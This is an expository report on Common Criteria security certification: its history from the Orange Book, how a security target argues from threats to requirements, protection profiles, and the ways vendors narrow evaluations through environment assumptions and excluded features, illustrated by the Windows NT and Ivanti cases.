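# Common Criteria security evaluation as a precedent for argued security assurance

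## What Common Criteria is and how a certificate comes about

Common Criteria is the international standard for judging the security of information technology products such as firewalls, operating systems, smart cards and office printers. The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 15408. A vendor who wants a certificate writes down what the product protects, against whom and under which assumptions. An accredited laboratory checks those claims. A national or European body, called the scheme, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

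Common Criteria certification exists because buyers cannot check a product's security themselves. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a survey of the ways evaluations fail, gives the example of a government agency that needs a firewall or a router and relies on certification because it has no practical way to audit the product's internals. Patel used to carry out such evaluations at an accredited American laboratory. The current edition of the standard (Common Criteria, 2022) divides the buyer's problem into whether the security controls are sufficient, meaning that they would counter the threats if they all worked as described, and whether they are correct, meaning that they do work as described. For example, a firewall's controls are insufficient if they filter the wrong traffic, even with flawless code, and incorrect if a programming error lets attackers in despite the right rules. Many owners of valuable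 data lack the knowledge or resources to judge sufficiency or correctness, and they would rather not rely on the developer's claims.

The second question is harder for an outsider to answer, and the U.S. National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) explains why. The report distinguishes functionality from assurance. Functionality is what the user gets, such as a login screen or control over who may open a file. Assurance is the ground for believing that these mechanisms work, and usually nothing on the screen shows it. The report compares two painted picnic tables that look identical, although only one is made of pressure-treated lumber. A computer is harder to judge than a table because even a professional evaluator cannot examine all of it. Evaluators therefore rely on indirect evidence: the developer's working methods, documentation, and testing. The report accepts that two identical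 products could receive different ratings because only one came with design documents, since a rating expresses the evaluator's confidence, which depends on the evidence.

### From the Orange Book to CC:2022

The first criteria grew out of a problem the US Air Force faced around 1970. It wanted to process classified information on mainframes that people without a security clearance also used, but a Defense Science Board task force reported that existing technology could not keep the information from those users. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), the Department of Defense spent most of the 1970s paying research contractors to build secure operating systems. It then decided instead to publish criteria that commercial vendors would build their products to meet, and to have government teams grade the results. The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria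 (TCSEC), called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, appeared on 15 August 1983. The department adopted it as a standard in December 1985, according to FAS's web page *The Rainbow Books*.

The Orange Book rated systems on a single scale, from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Each class above D prescribed both a set of security functions and a degree of assurance. According to the summary that the National Research Council reprinted, a C2 system must hold individual users accountable through logins and audit records. A B1 system must also attach sensitivity labels to data and use them to control access. A1 adds no functions to B3 but requires formal specification and verification of the design.

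According to the National Research Council's committee, defenders of bundling functions with assurance argued that evaluators work faster when they see many products at the same rating, that vendors know what to build, and that buyers who couldn't choose a sensible set of features themselves can simply ask for a B1. But vendors got no credit for anything that didn't fit the rating scale. The Orange Book also largely left out protections for data integrity, which mattered to commercial customers. None of the computers rated by then had been evaluated with its network software, although many would end up on networks.

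Applying the text also proved harder than its writers expected. An early draft gave IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access on mainframes, as an example of a likely C2 product, but in 1984 RACF was evaluated as only C1. The record does not give the reason, but Lipner reports that discussion at the time centred on RACF's failure to guarantee that new files would contain no data left over from deleted ones. Vendors and evaluators argued for years in a shared online forum about what the text meant. One entry from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The Orange Book had no counterpart to the later security target, a document in which the vendor states, before evaluation begins, what the product will be evaluated against.

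In 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published joint criteria, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which graded a product's security functions separately from its assurance. Classes F1 to F10 described functions. F1 to F5 roughly followed the Orange Book from C1 to B3, and the rest covered matters it had neglected, such as integrity, availability and networks. Levels E0 to E6 described how thoroughly evaluators examined the product. They tested it at E1, had access to detailed design and source code at E3, and required formal models at E6. The American committee thought the separation a good idea on the whole, provided that assurance did not become "a victim of commercial expediency". It also reported a common worry that, under unbundled criteria, somebody could specify a product with sophisticated access controls but no audit trail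 and get it evaluated. Common Criteria also separates functions from assurance and is open to both objections.

Canada's criteria, the CTCPEC of 1993, grew out of the Orange Book but avoided several of its problems, and evaluators in both Canada and the United States used them. The American evaluation centre accepted only American vendors, so other countries had set up rival schemes. A vendor who sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through evaluation twice, and by then this duplication had become expensive. Talks about a common scheme began in the early 1990s. By the end of the decade, the governments of Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States had merged the three sets of criteria into the Common Criteria.

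The current edition, CC:2022, is the first major revision since 2017. Part 1 sets out the general model and vocabulary. Part 2 catalogues security functions and Part 3 catalogues assurance measures, keeping ITSEC's separation of the two. Part 4, which is new, gives rules for deriving evaluation methods for particular kinds of product. Part 5 collects ready-made packages of requirements, most of which were previously in Part 3. A companion standard, the Common Evaluation Methodology (ISO/IEC 18045), breaks each assurance requirement into work units, the concrete checks that an evaluator must carry out and document.

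None of these volumes prescribes what a given product must do. A vendor can have almost any product evaluated for almost any security property, and the introduction to Common Criteria warns that applying the standard with unsuitable methods or irrelevant properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results".

### The basic terms, applied to an office printer

Suppose a vendor wants a certificate for an office printer that also scans, copies and stores documents on an internal disk. The target of evaluation (TOE) is the part of the product that is evaluated. Here it might be the printer's main board, disk and firmware, but not the fax module or the phone app. The operational environment is everything outside the TOE that the printer's security depends on, from the office network to the lock on the copy-room door. The evaluated configuration is the exact version and settings the certificate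 covers, for instance firmware 4.2 with wireless printing switched off.

The security target (ST) is the document in which the vendor states its security claims for this one printer. The laboratory evaluates the printer against it. A protection profile (PP) is a reusable set of security requirements for a type of product. A group of government buyers could write one for office printers, and the vendor could then claim in its security target that the printer meets it.

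These documents contain two kinds of requirement. A security functional requirement (SFR) is a standardised statement of what the product must do for security, for example that the printer must identify a user before it releases a stored document. Vendors derive these requirements from threats. A security assurance requirement (SAR) is a standardised statement of what the developer and the evaluator must do to justify confidence in the product. For example, the vendor must describe every interface through which someone could reach the stored documents, and the laboratory must test the login itself instead of accepting the vendor's test results.

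An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is one of seven packages of assurance requirements, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the printer more deeply, not that the printer has more or stronger protections.

### From contract to certificate

The vendor starts the process, chooses the laboratory and pays it. Some vendors also hire a consultant to help with the paperwork. The first document is the security target, which begins with a decision about which parts of the product to evaluate. Patel has seen this decision go wrong in two ways. Sales and marketing staff push to certify as much of the product as possible, while consultants tend to look for the smallest claim that a laboratory will still evaluate. Including another company's software library may oblige the vendor to give the laboratory design documents that nobody can supply. The product can still get a certificate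 if the evaluation leaves out the features that customers use most.

The laboratory evaluates the security target before it judges the product, because a product cannot pass if its security target has failed. The evaluators check that the document is complete and consistent, and the boundary of the target of evaluation often changes during this check. Patel cites a published security target whose revision history records that the vendor enlarged the target of evaluation in response to the certifiers' observation reports.

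The evaluators then set up the product in its evaluated configuration by following the vendor's own guidance, which tests whether a customer's administrator could do the same. They read the design documents that the chosen assurance requirements call for and may inspect security at the development site. They also run tests, many of which involve deliberately doing something wrong. With a router, an evaluator may present a broken chain of digital certificates and watch the network traffic to see whether the device rejects it, and for the right reason. With the printer, an evaluator might send a confidential document, enter another user's code and record what happens. The evaluators also search for vulnerabilities.

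All of this goes into the evaluation technical report (ETR), which gives the overall verdict, pass or fail, and the justification for it. The laboratory sends the report to the scheme, whose reviewers question anything they find unconvincing. If they are satisfied, the scheme issues the certificate and its own certification report. Common Criteria places certification outside the scope of the standard and leaves each scheme to organise it, which is one reason recognition between countries needed a separate agreement.

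Anyone can read the security target and the certification report, and protection profiles are generally public too. The evaluation technical report is not public, and because laboratories owe their clients strict confidentiality, the vendor's design documents and the raw test records normally aren't either. A buyer can therefore see what the vendor claimed and that the laboratory and the scheme accepted it, but very little of the evidence they relied on.

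### What a certificate claims

According to Patel, the certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined this version of the product, in this configuration, against the requirements in its security target, using the common methodology, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. It rests on the laboratory's formal finding that all the assurance requirements have been met, and that this provides the specified level of assurance that the target of evaluation meets its functional requirements.

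The certificate therefore covers only the evaluated features, settings and software release, and it does not guarantee that the product is free of vulnerabilities. Official catalogues of certified products can also mislead, since they often name the whole commercial product when the laboratory evaluated only part of it. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) reports an interview with Mariia Bakhtina, who studies certification data at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. She said that most people take "certified" to mean that a product meets all the criteria it ought to meet, when in practice it means that the product meets the criteria its vendor claimed. She advises a procurement manager with an hour to spare to look up the exact version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and anything declared out of scope. Security targets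 usually run to about 100 pages at most, and she doubts that an hour is enough for a newcomer.

Even when the version matches the certified one, the buyer can rely on the assurance only if the security problem in the security target is the buyer's own, the buyer's environment meets the document's requirements, and the administrator follows the guidance that was part of the evaluation. For example, if the security target requires a locked room and an office leaves its printer in a public corridor, the office cannot rely on the assurance, even though the printer is certified.

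According to the standard, people will probably find new flaws once a certified product is in use. The developer can then repair the product or rewrite the security target so that the flaw falls outside the scope of the evaluation. Either change may invalidate the old result, and keeping the assurance requires a new evaluation.

### The security target as a relative of the assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated context. Its author lays out the reasoning from the evidence to the claim so that a critic can find and challenge any weak step.

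A security target is an early relative of the assurance case because it contains an argument as well as a list of features. The vendor has to show that the functional requirements achieve the security objectives for the product, and that these objectives, together with those for the environment, counter the threats. If the argument is sound, a product that meets its requirements will counter the threats in an environment that meets its objectives. The vendor thus answers the buyer's first question, sufficiency, in writing, where anyone can dispute it. The answer to the second question, correctness, depends on the laboratory's evidence, most of which is in a report the buyer never sees.

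## How a security target turns threats into requirements

The vendor builds the argument for sufficiency in four stages. The security problem definition describes what could go wrong, and the objectives describe in ordinary language what would prevent it. The functional requirements restate the product's share of the objectives in standardised sentences, and the summary specification explains how the product meets those requirements. Two rationales connect the first three stages, one for the objectives and one for the requirements.

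Part 1 of Common Criteria gives the rules for each stage. ISO and IEC replaced their 2022 edition of Part 1 in May 2026. The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists the main changes as revised terminology, adjustments to the rules for packages and add-on modules, and corrections. The chapters on threats, objectives and requirements keep their 2022 headings and order.

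Take a network gateway, a box that connects an office network to the internet. Its administrators work from home, so they log in and change its settings over the internet. The vendor wants a security target that covers this remote administration.

### The security problem

A security problem definition can contain threats, organisational security policies and assumptions. It need not contain all three.

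A threat consists of an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. The agent may be a hacker, a careless user, a computer process or even an accident, and the author can describe the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. One of the examples in Common Criteria is a hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment whom somebody pays to copy confidential files from a company's network. Authors label each statement so that they can refer to it later. The gateway's vendor might write:

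- T.SESSION: an attacker on the internet reads or alters an administrator's session, or opens a session and gives the gateway commands.

An organisational security policy is a rule that the product or its surroundings must follow, whether or not anyone can name the attack it prevents. The organisation that runs the product may impose it, or a legislature or regulator may. The gateway's buyers include government offices, so the vendor adds:

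- P.CRYPTO: the gateway uses only encryption algorithms from the national approved list.

An assumption is a statement about the operational environment that the evaluators take as true and do not test. The vendor can't make assumptions about the product itself, because the evaluation exists to check claims about the product. For the gateway there is one:

- A.ROOM: the gateway stands in a locked room that only administrators can enter.

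As with the printer in the corridor, the argument doesn't hold for a gateway kept elsewhere.

### Objectives for the product and its environment

The objectives are a short statement of the intended solution, which a knowledgeable buyer should be able to understand without learning the standard's technical language. The vendor divides them between the product and its environment:

- O.CHANNEL: the gateway keeps every administrator session confidential and unaltered, using approved encryption.
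- O.LOGIN: the gateway authenticates every administrator before it accepts a command.
- OE.ROOM: the owner keeps the gateway in a locked room and admits only administrators.

Because of this division, the laboratory checks whether the gateway achieves O.CHANNEL and O.LOGIN but assumes that OE.ROOM is achieved. Common Criteria gives three reasons for leaving some controls unexamined. The standard suits products and the places where vendors develop them, but not the guards and procedures at a customer's site. Checking every control would cost too much. And somebody may already have evaluated a control, as when an operating system's vendor requires a firewall that another laboratory has certified.

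The division also lets vendors proceed when evidence is missing. If another company's component can't be evaluated because its maker won't supply the documents, the component counts as part of the environment, and the security target must include an objective that it works as intended. If the gateway's encryption came from a library of this kind, the vendor's argument would depend on code the laboratory had not examined.

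The vendor next writes the security objectives rationale, which has two parts. The first is a tracing, which lists the threats, policies and assumptions that each objective addresses. Every objective must trace to at least one of them, and each of them needs at least one objective. An objective for the product can't trace to an assumption, since assumptions concern only the environment.

The second part is a justification, in which the vendor has to explain why achieving all the objectives that trace to a threat counters that threat. For T.SESSION, the vendor might explain that O.CHANNEL prevents an attacker from altering a session or learning a password from it, and that O.LOGIN prevents anyone without valid credentials from giving commands. Some justifications are much shorter. In one of the standard's examples, the threat is that someone reads confidential information in transit between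 A and B, the objective is to keep that information confidential, and the whole justification is "T17 is directly countered by OT12".

"Countered" can mean less than a buyer might expect. Vendors may counter a threat by making the attack impossible, by making it harder or less likely to succeed, or by limiting the damage. The standard's examples of limiting damage include keeping backups and insuring the asset. O.LOGIN only makes an attack harder, because an attacker might still guess a password.

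### The catalogue of functional requirements

An objective such as O.LOGIN doesn't specify, for example, whether a user may see a status page before logging in. Vendors therefore have to translate the product's objectives into sentences from the catalogue in Part 2. With standard wording, evaluators know precisely what to check, and buyers can compare security targets by different authors. Vendors don't have to translate objectives for the environment, because nobody evaluates them.

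The catalogue has four levels. A class covers a broad subject, such as identification and authentication (FIA), and is divided into families, such as user authentication (FIA_UAU). Each family contains components, which are the units that authors select, and each component contains elements, which are single requirements. For example, the element FIA_UAU.2.1 requires the product to authenticate each user successfully before it allows any other action on that user's behalf, so the product must not show a user the status page before login.

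Part 2 of Common Criteria lists seven components for user authentication. Besides FIA_UAU.2, they include authentication that nobody can forge, single-use authentication, and asking users to authenticate again. A higher number within a family of components does not always mean a stronger requirement. In the physical protection family, FPT_PHP.1 requires that an inspection can reveal tampering. FPT_PHP.2 includes that requirement and adds an automatic warning to a designated person. FPT_PHP.3 requires the product to resist tampering by responding automatically, but does not include either of the other two.

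The gateway's vendor could therefore have made physical protection a requirement on the product, and the laboratory would have evaluated it. The vendor chose to rely on the locked room instead. That is reasonable for equipment that is normally kept in a server room, but it would make little sense for a payment card, which a thief can carry away.

Many components depend on others. FPT_STM.2, for example, lets an authorised user set the product's clock. It depends on FPT_STM.1, which requires reliable time stamps, and on FMT_SMR.1, which concerns the roles that users can have. An author who selects FPT_STM.2 must also include these components or stronger versions of them, or explain why the security target can do without them, for example because the product's environment meets the need. A functional requirement can also depend on an assurance requirement. FPT_RCV.1 covers products that need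 human help to return to a secure state after a failure, and it depends on a requirement that the vendor write guidance for users.

### Four ways to adapt a requirement

Catalogue entries are templates, and authors adapt them with four operations.

Assignment means filling in a blank. FIA_AFL.1 requires the product to detect when a certain number of login attempts have failed and then to take certain actions, but leaves the number and the actions blank. The gateway's vendor might fill in "3" and "bar the user".

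Selection means choosing from a list. In an example from Part 1 of Common Criteria, a profile lets vendors protect a communication channel with the IPsec, SSH, TLS or HTTPS protocol. A choice can add requirements. A vendor who selects IPsec must also include another component, FCS_IPSEC.1, which contains requirements for that protocol.

Iteration means using the same component more than once. The gateway encrypts its sessions with AES and proves its identity with RSA signatures. The vendor therefore includes FCS_COP.1, the component for cryptographic operations, once for each algorithm and gives the two versions different labels.

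Refinement means adding detail to a requirement. For example, the vendor could refine FIA_UAU.2 to say that users must authenticate with a username and password. A refined requirement must be stricter than the original, so that any product that meets the new version also meets the old one. It must also stay on the original's subject, so an author can't add a rule about electromagnetic radiation to a requirement about audit logs.

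The rule that refinements must be stricter has one exception, which lets an author limit a requirement to some of the users, data or operations it would otherwise cover. In the standard's example, a refinement makes FIA_UAU.2 apply only to users who connect from the internet. With this refinement, the gateway could let anyone inside the office change its settings without logging in, and the security target would still list FIA_UAU.2. A buyer who looks only at the component names would miss this. Authors can't use the exception on requirements they take from a protection profile.

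If the catalogue has no suitable component, the author may define a new one, called an extended component. It must resemble the existing components in style and detail, and evaluators must be able to determine systematically whether a product meets it.

A protection profile can leave blanks and choices open for vendors to complete. A security target can't, because it describes one actual product.

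### The gateway's tracing table

The gateway's vendor selects three components. FTP_TRP.1 requires a trusted path, a protected connection between the gateway and its remote administrators. The two versions of FCS_COP.1 specify the encryption and signature algorithms. FIA_UAU.2 requires users to log in before they do anything else. The table combines the tracings from both rationales.

| Objective | Part of the problem it addresses | Requirements that achieve it |
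|---|---|---|
| O.CHANNEL | T.SESSION, P.CRYPTO | FTP_TRP.1, FCS_COP.1 (AES), FCS_COP.1 (RSA) |
| O.LOGIN | T.SESSION | FIA_UAU.2 |
| OE.ROOM | A.ROOM | None, since the environment is not evaluated |

The rationale for the requirements follows the same pattern as the rationale for the objectives. Every functional requirement must trace to at least one objective for the product, and every such objective needs at least one requirement. The vendor must then show that a product meeting all the requirements traced to an objective achieves that objective.

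Deleting FIA_UAU.2 would leave O.LOGIN without a requirement, so the tracing would be incomplete and the security target would fail. An evaluator could find this mistake without knowing anything about gateways, because the table would have an empty cell.

Deleting both versions of FCS_COP.1 causes a different failure. FTP_TRP.1 still traces to O.CHANNEL, so no cell is empty and the tracing is complete. But the justification fails, because O.CHANNEL requires approved encryption and a gateway could provide a trusted path with an algorithm that isn't on the national list. To notice this, the evaluator has to read the objective and the requirement and consider whether the requirement achieves the objective.

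How the vendor words the objectives affects which of these checks will catch an error. When the objectives are broad, a complete table is weak evidence that the requirements meet them. Suppose the vendor had written a single objective, that the gateway protects remote administration, and listed all the requirements beside it. Deleting FIA_UAU.2 would then leave no empty cell, and only a careful reading of the justification would reveal that administrators no longer have to log in.

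Assurance requirements don't appear in the table because they don't help counter threats, but the vendor must still explain why they suit the problem. For example, Common Criteria treats a security target as inconsistent if it describes very capable attackers but requires little or no vulnerability analysis.

The last stage is the summary specification, in which the vendor outlines the technical means the product uses to meet each functional requirement. FIA_UAU.2 doesn't specify how administrators prove who they are, so the gateway's vendor would explain here whether they use a password, a hardware token or both. This is often the most informative part for a technical buyer, but it is only an overview. Evaluators may notice if it contradicts the design documents, but the standard doesn't separately require them to check that it describes the implementation accurately.

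### The shorter form without product objectives

Authors can also use a shorter form called direct rationale, which omits the objectives for the product and traces the functional requirements straight to the threats and policies. It keeps the objectives for the environment and their rationale. The author adds descriptions in ordinary language to the requirements to make up for the missing objectives. Common Criteria recommends placing the explanation under each threat, where readers can see which requirements are meant to counter it.

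In this form, the gateway's vendor would list FTP_TRP.1, both versions of FCS_COP.1 and FIA_UAU.2 under T.SESSION and explain how they counter that threat together. The document becomes shorter, and the vendor no longer has to write an objective that only restates a threat in reverse, like the one in the standard's example about information in transit.

However, the short form weakens one of the mechanical checks. In the full form, deleting FIA_UAU.2 left O.LOGIN without a requirement. In the short form, T.SESSION would still have three requirements, so the tracing would look complete, and the evaluator could find the gap only by examining the explanation. Buyers also lose the plain statement of what the product is meant to achieve and have to rely on the descriptions that accompany the requirements.

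A security target in the short form can claim conformance only to a protection profile that also uses it.

### Following a protection profile

A protection profile supplies threats, objectives and requirements, so a vendor who claims one doesn't have to work them all out alone. The profile may come from a government or other large buyer, a technical community, or a group of vendors who want a common minimum for their products. Whoever writes it decides whether a security target must show strict, demonstrable or exact conformance, none of which allows the target to conform only in part.

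Under strict conformance, the security target must contain everything in the profile and may add to it. The product must do at least as much as the profile requires, and the target cannot demand more of the environment than the profile does. For example, if a gateway profile assumed a locked room, a vendor could build tamper resistance into the gateway and drop the assumption. But the vendor could not add an assumption that nobody can intercept administrator sessions, because this would remove a threat that the profile expects the product to counter.

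Demonstrable conformance lets the vendor solve the profile's problem in another way if the vendor can show that the result is equivalent or more restrictive. For example, a profile might require a trusted path to each administrator, but the administrators of one vendor's product all work through a central management server. That vendor could specify a protected channel to the server and try to show that it is equivalent. This freedom suits types of product that vendors build in very different ways, but it makes security targets harder to compare.

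Under exact conformance, the security target must have the same problem definition, objectives and requirements as the profile, with nothing added, every blank filled in and every choice made. Vendors can still refine or repeat requirements and use any options the profile provides. Some of these options become mandatory if the product has a certain function, so a vendor can't leave a weak function out of the evaluation just by not mentioning it.

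The collaborative protection profile for network devices, which covers equipment such as routers and switches, requires exact conformance. If the gateway's vendor claimed this profile, the vendor could not add a requirement to the security target for any of the gateway's security features that the profile neither requires nor offers as an option.

Exact conformance was in use before CC:2022 made it a formal part of the standard, and evaluations that use it have longer to move to the new edition. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), a summary by the evaluation company atsec, new evaluations under the previous edition had to start by 30 June 2024, but those with exact conformance have until 31 December 2026. Until the end of 2027, vendors may base new evaluations under CC:2022 on profiles written for the previous edition.

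The main benefit of a profile is that it makes products comparable. If two gateways conform exactly to the same profile, a buyer knows that both were evaluated against the same threats and requirements, and needs to compare only how the vendors completed the parts the profile left open. The buyer can also name the profile in a call for tenders and reject products that don't conform.

The vendor loses the ability to fit the claims to the product. Under exact conformance, additional protections earn no credit in the certificate. Vendors also made this complaint about the Orange Book. A profile may also cover less than the product that people buy. The Security IC Protection Profile, which Common Criteria quotes as an example, is for security chips such as those in smart cards. It covers the processor, the memory and certain software from the chip's manufacturer, but not the other software that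 runs on the chip.

Authors can deal with this by building profiles on top of one another. They might combine a profile for chips with one for card operating systems to make a smart card profile, then build profiles for payment cards or electronic passports on that. Profiles that demand exact conformance can't be built on, because another author could then add requirements that the original authors never considered. A vendor can claim two of them together only if each lists the other as permitted.

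### Whether the list of threats is complete

Both rationales start from the threats the author has written down. Suppose the gateway's vendor narrows T.SESSION to cover attackers who read or alter an administrator's session, but not those who open one themselves. O.LOGIN then addresses no part of the problem. Since every objective must have a purpose, the vendor has to remove O.LOGIN, and FIA_UAU.2 with it. The shorter security target has complete tracing and sound justifications, but it no longer requires the gateway to authenticate anyone before obeying a command.

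Deleting a requirement makes the security target fail unless the vendor also deletes the reason for it. Because everything in the target must have a purpose, a vendor who deletes the reason must delete the requirement too.

Common Criteria calls the security problem definition "axiomatic", meaning that the standard doesn't cover how an author arrives at the threats. A reader may therefore see only the threats that the vendor kept, and not those it considered and rejected. A note adds that the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on the quality of the security problem definition, and that it is often worth spending significant resources on it. The note refers authors to ISO/IEC 15446 for guidance.

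Omissions can be honest. For example, authors disagree about how far to trust administrators. Profiles and security targets differ on this, but they typically include the assumption that administrators always follow the product's security policies, according to a definition reproduced in Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025). Yet the examples of threats in Part 1 include a system administrator who violates users' privacy. One gateway vendor could list a dishonest administrator as a threat, another could assume that all administrators are honest, and both security targets could pass.

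A few rules limit how much a vendor can leave out. The security target must not describe the product type misleadingly, and the standard gives the example of a "firewall" that is secure only if everyone who can connect through it is harmless. Evaluators may also find an assumption unrealistic for the type of product. These rules exclude gross cases, but not necessarily the shortened T.SESSION, because what remains is a realistic threat that the gateway does counter.

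A protection profile is a stronger safeguard, because a vendor who claims it can't drop its threats. The threats are chosen by the profile's authors, who may include buyers with different interests, rather than by one vendor. But a threat that these authors overlook will be missing from the security target of every product that follows the profile exactly. A vendor who notices the gap can add the threat under strict conformance. Exact conformance makes products easiest to compare, but it doesn't let the vendor add the threat, so the vendor has to persuade the authors to change the profile.

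Demanding proof that the list of threats is complete would be unfair, because attackers can invent methods that nobody has thought of. Any argument about security has to start from some view of what attackers might do. The security target at least makes that view public, so buyers can compare it with the threats to their own organisation. The introduction to the 2026 ISO/IEC edition advises buyers to consider carefully which security properties the laboratory evaluated and whether the product suits their needs. This advice is hard to follow for the many buyers who rely on certificates because they can't judge for themselves whether a product's security is sufficient.

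## Assumptions about the environment and the evaluated configuration

A vendor can list a threat in the security target but rely on the operational environment to counter it, which leaves the laboratory nothing to test for that threat. For example, the evaluators assume that the owner of a gateway will provide a locked room for it.

Common Criteria gives examples of assumptions about places, people and connections. Some assumptions are easier to satisfy than others. An owner can put the administrators' consoles in a restricted area, but it is harder to ensure that users never write down their passwords.

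### Assumptions in a published profile

Version 4.0 of the collaborative protection profile for network devices (ND iTC, 2025) lists twelve typical assumptions. Seven apply to every device, and the table shows six of these.

| Subject | Wording in the profile | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | "physically protected in its operational environment" | Provide physical security that matches the value of the device and its data |
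| Other software | "not being a general-purpose computing platform" | Install nothing unrelated to networking |
| Passing traffic | "does not provide any assurance regarding the protection of traffic that traverses it" | Protect this traffic by other means |
| Administrators | "trusted and to act in the best interest of security for the organization" | Appoint trained people who follow the guidance |
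| Updates | "updated by an Administrator on a regular basis" | Install updates that fix known vulnerabilities |
| Disposal | "no unauthorised access possible for sensitive residual information" | Make keys and passwords unreadable before discarding the device |

The profile contains no requirements against the threats that these assumptions cover. For example, it has none on tamper protection.

The assumption about other software concerns what administrators do, so it holds even if the device has an interface through which they could install a program. The evaluators therefore need not consider what would happen if somebody used that interface.

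The assumption about traffic may surprise a buyer, since a router mainly carries other people's data. The profile covers data that starts or ends at the device, such as administrator sessions and logs. Additional profiles and modules cover the protection of passing traffic for particular kinds of device, such as firewalls.

The assumption about updates conflicts with the certificate, because an owner who installs every update will soon be running a version the laboratory never examined.

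### Three ways to narrow an evaluation

Vendors can leave components outside the boundary, hand functions to the environment, or tell administrators to switch features off.

Everything outside the boundary counts as environment, including the rest of the same product. Common Criteria allows part of a product to be evaluated but warns against presenting the result as an evaluation of the whole. Patel advises vendors to write down, before they sign a contract, who will provide the design documents and test access for each component, so that they don't promise evidence nobody can supply. If they can't name anyone, they should get a commitment in writing or move the boundary. Moving it during the evaluation means changing everything built on it. The revision history of Red Hat's security target for its JBoss application server records moves in both directions, with one revision removing requirements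 and a later one adding components.

Handing a function to the environment is harder to notice. Suppose the gateway's vendor decides that administrators will log in through the company directory, the server that holds all employees' accounts. The vendor replaces O.LOGIN, an objective for the gateway, with an objective for the environment that requires the directory to authenticate every administrator. Objectives for the environment may trace to threats as well as to assumptions, so T.SESSION is still covered and the tracing is complete. But FIA_UAU.2 no longer traces to an objective, so the vendor removes it. The argument is as sound as before, but nobody evaluates how the directory checks passwords.

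A company that already runs a directory has good reason to use it, and may also have good reasons to keep the gateway's logs on a separate server and get the time from another. Patel is concerned that such decisions, though each may be reasonable, can together leave the laboratory with little to examine.

The third method uses the instructions for administrators. Most products have many settings, and some combinations would break the security requirements, so the vendor's guidance permits only certain combinations. The guidance and the security target can conflict when different people write them. According to Patel, the instructions for reaching the certified state sometimes disable a feature claimed in the security target.

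### Windows NT without a network

Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating under the Orange Book in the summer of 1995. *Windows NT Network Security* (Kelley and Mayson, 1997), a guide for managers at the US Department of Energy, lists what an administrator had to do for a C2 system: allow no network access, remove or disable the floppy disk drives, and tighten the standard file permissions. Novell, which sold a competing network system, told its customers that installing a network board took Windows NT out of its evaluated configuration. Novell had an interest in saying so, but the guide's ban on network access supports the claim.

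Microsoft had also left some components out of the evaluation. It explained in a support article that it did this to save time, not because they would have failed.

Anyone who could start a Windows NT computer from a floppy disk could bypass Windows NT altogether. According to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), a consultant demonstrated this at a conference in Washington by using commercial utilities to read, copy and delete protected files without leaving a trace. The head of Microsoft's evaluation team said the evaluators had used two Compaq computers with disabled floppy drives. He said owners had to restrict access to the power switch, the drive and the case.

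Security experts told the reporter that users rarely followed such precautions. Several of the article's sources had links to companies that sold circuit cards for locking floppy drives, so they stood to gain from alarm about the problem. But Microsoft's team leader acknowledged that a smart user could get past the system's security features.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) planned to install Windows NT on every system connected to a 6,500-node network for sensitive but unclassified information. None of those computers could be in the evaluated configuration, because it excluded networked computers.

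A networked evaluation took four more years. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) announced a C2 rating for version 4.0 that covered servers and workstations in six roles, with and without a network.

### What one security target leaves out

Ivanti Connect Secure is a gateway that lets employees reach their company's applications from outside the office. Intertek Acumen Security's *Ivanti Connect Secure 22.2 Security Target* (2023) excludes two of the gateway's functions from the evaluation. These are single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once and then open several applications, and Layer 3 SSL VPN, which carries network traffic between the employee's computer and the company through an encrypted tunnel.

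Many customers buy such a gateway for these tunnels. In a data sheet, Ivanti describes its client software as a way to connect users securely to data-centre and cloud networks. The client can send all of a computer's traffic through the tunnel or only traffic for chosen destinations. The certificate gives a company that uses the gateway in this way no assurance about the tunnel.

The vendor disclosed the exclusion in the third sentence of the product description. The exclusion also fits the network device profile, which leaves traffic passing through the device to other profiles and modules. A later version of the gateway, 22.7R2, completed an evaluation against that profile in June 2025, according to the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme. A buyer can learn from such an evaluation how the gateway protects its administrators' sessions, checks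 updates and stores passwords. These protections matter because an attacker who gains control of the gateway may be able to reach the network behind it. But a buyer who sees a remote-access product in a catalogue of certified products would probably expect the certificate to cover remote access.

### Guidance documents and the evaluated configuration

Under Common Criteria, the instructions for reaching the evaluated configuration should differ from the product's general manual, which may permit many more settings. These instructions may allow a single configuration, or several whose differences do not matter for security. If they allow several, the product must meet its requirements in each.

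Evaluators are often the first people to test these instructions. Patel describes unpacking a device, following the vendor's documents and finding that steps were missing or in the wrong order, or that a menu had a different name in the current firmware. Sometimes the only way to recover was a factory reset. An ordinary administrator who gets stuck usually lacks the security target and test plan that an evaluator can consult.

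A device can also reach the evaluated configuration and then lose it. On some products, a new setting disappears at the next restart unless the administrator saves it separately. Evaluators test for this by changing a setting, restarting the device and checking whether the setting still applies. If the guidance leaves out the saving step, an administrator can follow every instruction and still lose the evaluated configuration at the first restart, and nobody has a reason to check because the device continues to work.

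Many administrators never see the special instructions, because vendors often put them in a separate Common Criteria supplement and administrators configure the product from the manuals they already know. Patel writes that administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists. In that case, the laboratory has examined a configuration that hardly anyone uses.

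Patel traces these failures to how vendors produce the documents. Technical writers or consultants often work from specifications, and nobody follows the finished text on a new device. The remedy takes little effort. Before the evaluation, the vendor asks someone who neither built the product nor wrote the guidance to take a new unit from its box to the evaluated configuration, using only the draft. The vendor then corrects the draft wherever that person got stuck.

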